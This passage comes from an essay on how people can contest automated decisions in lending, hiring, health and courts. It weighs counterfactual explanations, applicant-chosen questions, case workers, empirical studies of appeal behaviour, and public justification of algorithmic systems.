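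By this standard, counterfactual explanations are most useful for exposing discrimination. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough by itself to demand a review. In other cases, the person must show more. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, failed to get several low-skilled service jobs because of his answers on a personality test. Learning that a better result would have got him an interview would have helped him, but he would also have had to show that his illness explained the result and did not affect his work.

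Huang and Grote argue that a person should be able to rely on any true counterfactual, not just the one with the smallest change. They imagine a job applicant, Kenji, who would have been hired if he had either had one more year of experience or been white. An employer might report only the missing year, which would help Kenji with his next application but not with his complaint.

Discrimination can also appear only when protected features are changed together. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. Ruling this out for five protected features, each with one alternative value, requires testing 31 combinations of changes.

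Counterfactual explanations are less reliable for detecting when a model's general pattern does not fit a particular person. Huang and Grote describe a man, Yaojun, for whom a hospital's model predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. This link is usually due to a lack of iron, which does not apply to Yaojun because he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients often have too much iron. He can learn from the explanation which evidence to bring, but the explanation alone does not show that the prediction is wrong.

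The example also shows how difficult such evidence can be to judge. Thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue, so his diagnosis undermines the reason given for the prediction, but the prediction may still be correct. A layperson or a reviewer with no medical training could easily miss this.

Counterfactual explanations help least with errors in the data. In another of their examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has recorded her debt-to-income ratio incorrectly. She would notice the mistake if the bank told her that a ratio below a certain value would have been enough and she knew hers was already below it. But the bank could equally tell her that a larger deposit would have been enough. Showing her the record would take less work and would reveal every error she can recognise.

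### Letting people choose the questions

Huang and Grote's main proposal is to let affected people put a limited number of their own questions to the model. This would prevent the decision maker from choosing only the explanations that suit it. People could also draw on facts that only they know. Behm, for example, knew about his illness and had reports of good work from earlier jobs. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend a similar right and suggest that the GDPR may already provide it, although the CJEU has not held that it does.

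Two questions would be enough for the loan applicant. She first asks what the lender would have decided without the arrears, and learns that it would still have refused her. She then asks what it would have decided without both the arrears and the postcode, and learns that it would have approved the loan. Together with proof that the arrears are not hers, these answers establish that her postcode is what now prevents her from getting the loan. If she had been allowed only one question and had used it to remove the postcode, she would have got a refusal and might have given up.

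Choosing good questions becomes harder as records include more features. With 20 yes-or-no features, ten questions would cover fewer than one in 20 of the possible changes to one or two of them. Huang and Grote compare the person contesting a decision to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows everything about her own life but not which part of it matters. They suggest giving people general information about the features a model relies on most, and providing case workers who know the law, the subject and earlier complaints. A case worker could have told Behm to ask about the personality test. Case workers would probably help more than additional questions, but they are also the most expensive part of the proposal.

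Privacy is the main reason to limit how many questions a person can ask. Anyone who can ask enough questions may be able to reconstruct the model or infer sensitive facts about the people whose data trained it. A limit for each person does not fully solve this, because people can pool their answers, and a thousand refused applicants with ten questions each could ask 10,000. The lender could reduce the risk by answering only questions about small changes to the person's own record, and by giving the decision without the exact score. But these restrictions would hide some discrimination, such as a bias that appears only when several features change together.

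Lenders may also worry that people will learn how to game the model. Some applicants will use what they learn to become a better risk, for example by paying off arrears, but others may deceive the lender, for example by giving a friend's address. Lenders can check addresses and payment records, so the danger is greatest for facts that are easy to invent and hard to verify. Huang and Grote add that privileged people are usually better placed to exploit such knowledge, which could worsen existing inequalities.

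These objections are stronger against open access than against letting an applicant ask questions about a past decision, because she can no longer change the record the lender used. For a large and sensitive model, an independent expert could ask the questions for her and pass on only the answers.

### What people want from an appeal

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues at Delft University of Technology interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes about what they would need to contest an automated decision (*Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, 2025). They asked participants to imagine that a system designed for the city of Amsterdam had flagged them for illegal holiday rentals. The system, which the city had not put into use, estimates the probability of an illegal rental after somebody reports an address.

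Participants wanted help understanding the decision, often by talking to officials or outside advisers, and support in challenging it, including from others in the same position. They also wanted to know who was responsible for the system. These findings support the idea of case workers and suggest that a written explanation, however accurate, would not meet all these needs. The study had only 21 participants and used an imagined case, so it can show what some people want, but not how common these wishes are or whether meeting them would lead to more successful appeals.

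Explanations may also discourage appeals. In an experiment by University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin, 859 British adults imagined that a court had used AI to reach a decision against them. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release, the average intention to appeal on a seven-point scale was 5.26 among those given no explanation, 4.46 among those told how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those told how it had reached its recommendation. Confidence in the reliability of the process rose from 2.82 to 4.22.

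This would be good news for courts if the explanations had mainly discouraged hopeless appeals. The researchers present it that way, but the reported figures do not distinguish between correct and incorrect decisions. An explanation that made people feel respected could leave them less inclined to appeal even if the decision was wrong. A lender that wanted fewer complaints would benefit from that effect, so the number of appeals is a poor measure of how good its explanations are.

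Other experiments measure whether a process seems fair. In an online study in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, Yurrita Semperena (2025) found that explanations and the possibility of appeal both made decisions seem fairer. That study found no evidence that human oversight had this effect, but a later study in the same thesis found that human involvement did. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia report that people see AI judges as less fair than human ones, and that a hearing and more understandable decisions narrow the gap.

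*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes the value of contesting a decision as a way to correct mistakes from its value as a form of respect for the person concerned. Someone who loses an appeal after a proper hearing has still received that respect, but only if the hearing could have changed the result.

Better evidence would come from people with real cases. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations in the British justice system, found no studies of how AI affected people whose own cases it had helped to handle. It is therefore unknown whether explanations help people overturn wrong decisions in that system.

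### Individual appeals and public scrutiny

In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that individual explanations are the wrong focus when governments use algorithms. Counterfactual explanations help people get what they want, but only if they do what the system tells them. She imagines a child protection agency whose software tells parents how to keep their children, perhaps by moving house or getting mental health treatment. Parents would have little choice but to obey, without knowing whether the advice made sense. Each parent who complied would also make the system look more accurate, which would make it harder to reform.

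Pamuk thinks publishing the details of the model would not solve the problem, because most citizens cannot interpret them. Citizens would depend on experts, who often work for the companies that build these systems and have interests of their own. Pamuk would instead require officials to justify the system as a whole in public, by explaining why it pursues a particular goal, how well engineers trained it to do so, and who gains and loses from its use. Citizens could then judge it by political standards without understanding each calculation.

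This addresses questions that an appeal over one loan cannot settle, such as whether lenders should use postcodes at all. It also helps people who never complain because they lack the time, money or confidence. Pamuk's argument applies less directly to private lenders because she writes about governments, which answer to voters. However, a regulator could demand a similar justification from a lender.

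But public scrutiny cannot replace individual appeals. Huang and Grote object that relying only on institutions takes away people's ability to act for themselves. In practice, officials who review a system's goals and average effects also will not discover that one person's record contains another person's debts. If a regulator ordered the lender to reconsider all its past refusals without using postcodes, many people would get a loan without complaining, but the applicant with three marks would still have to get the arrears entry corrected herself.
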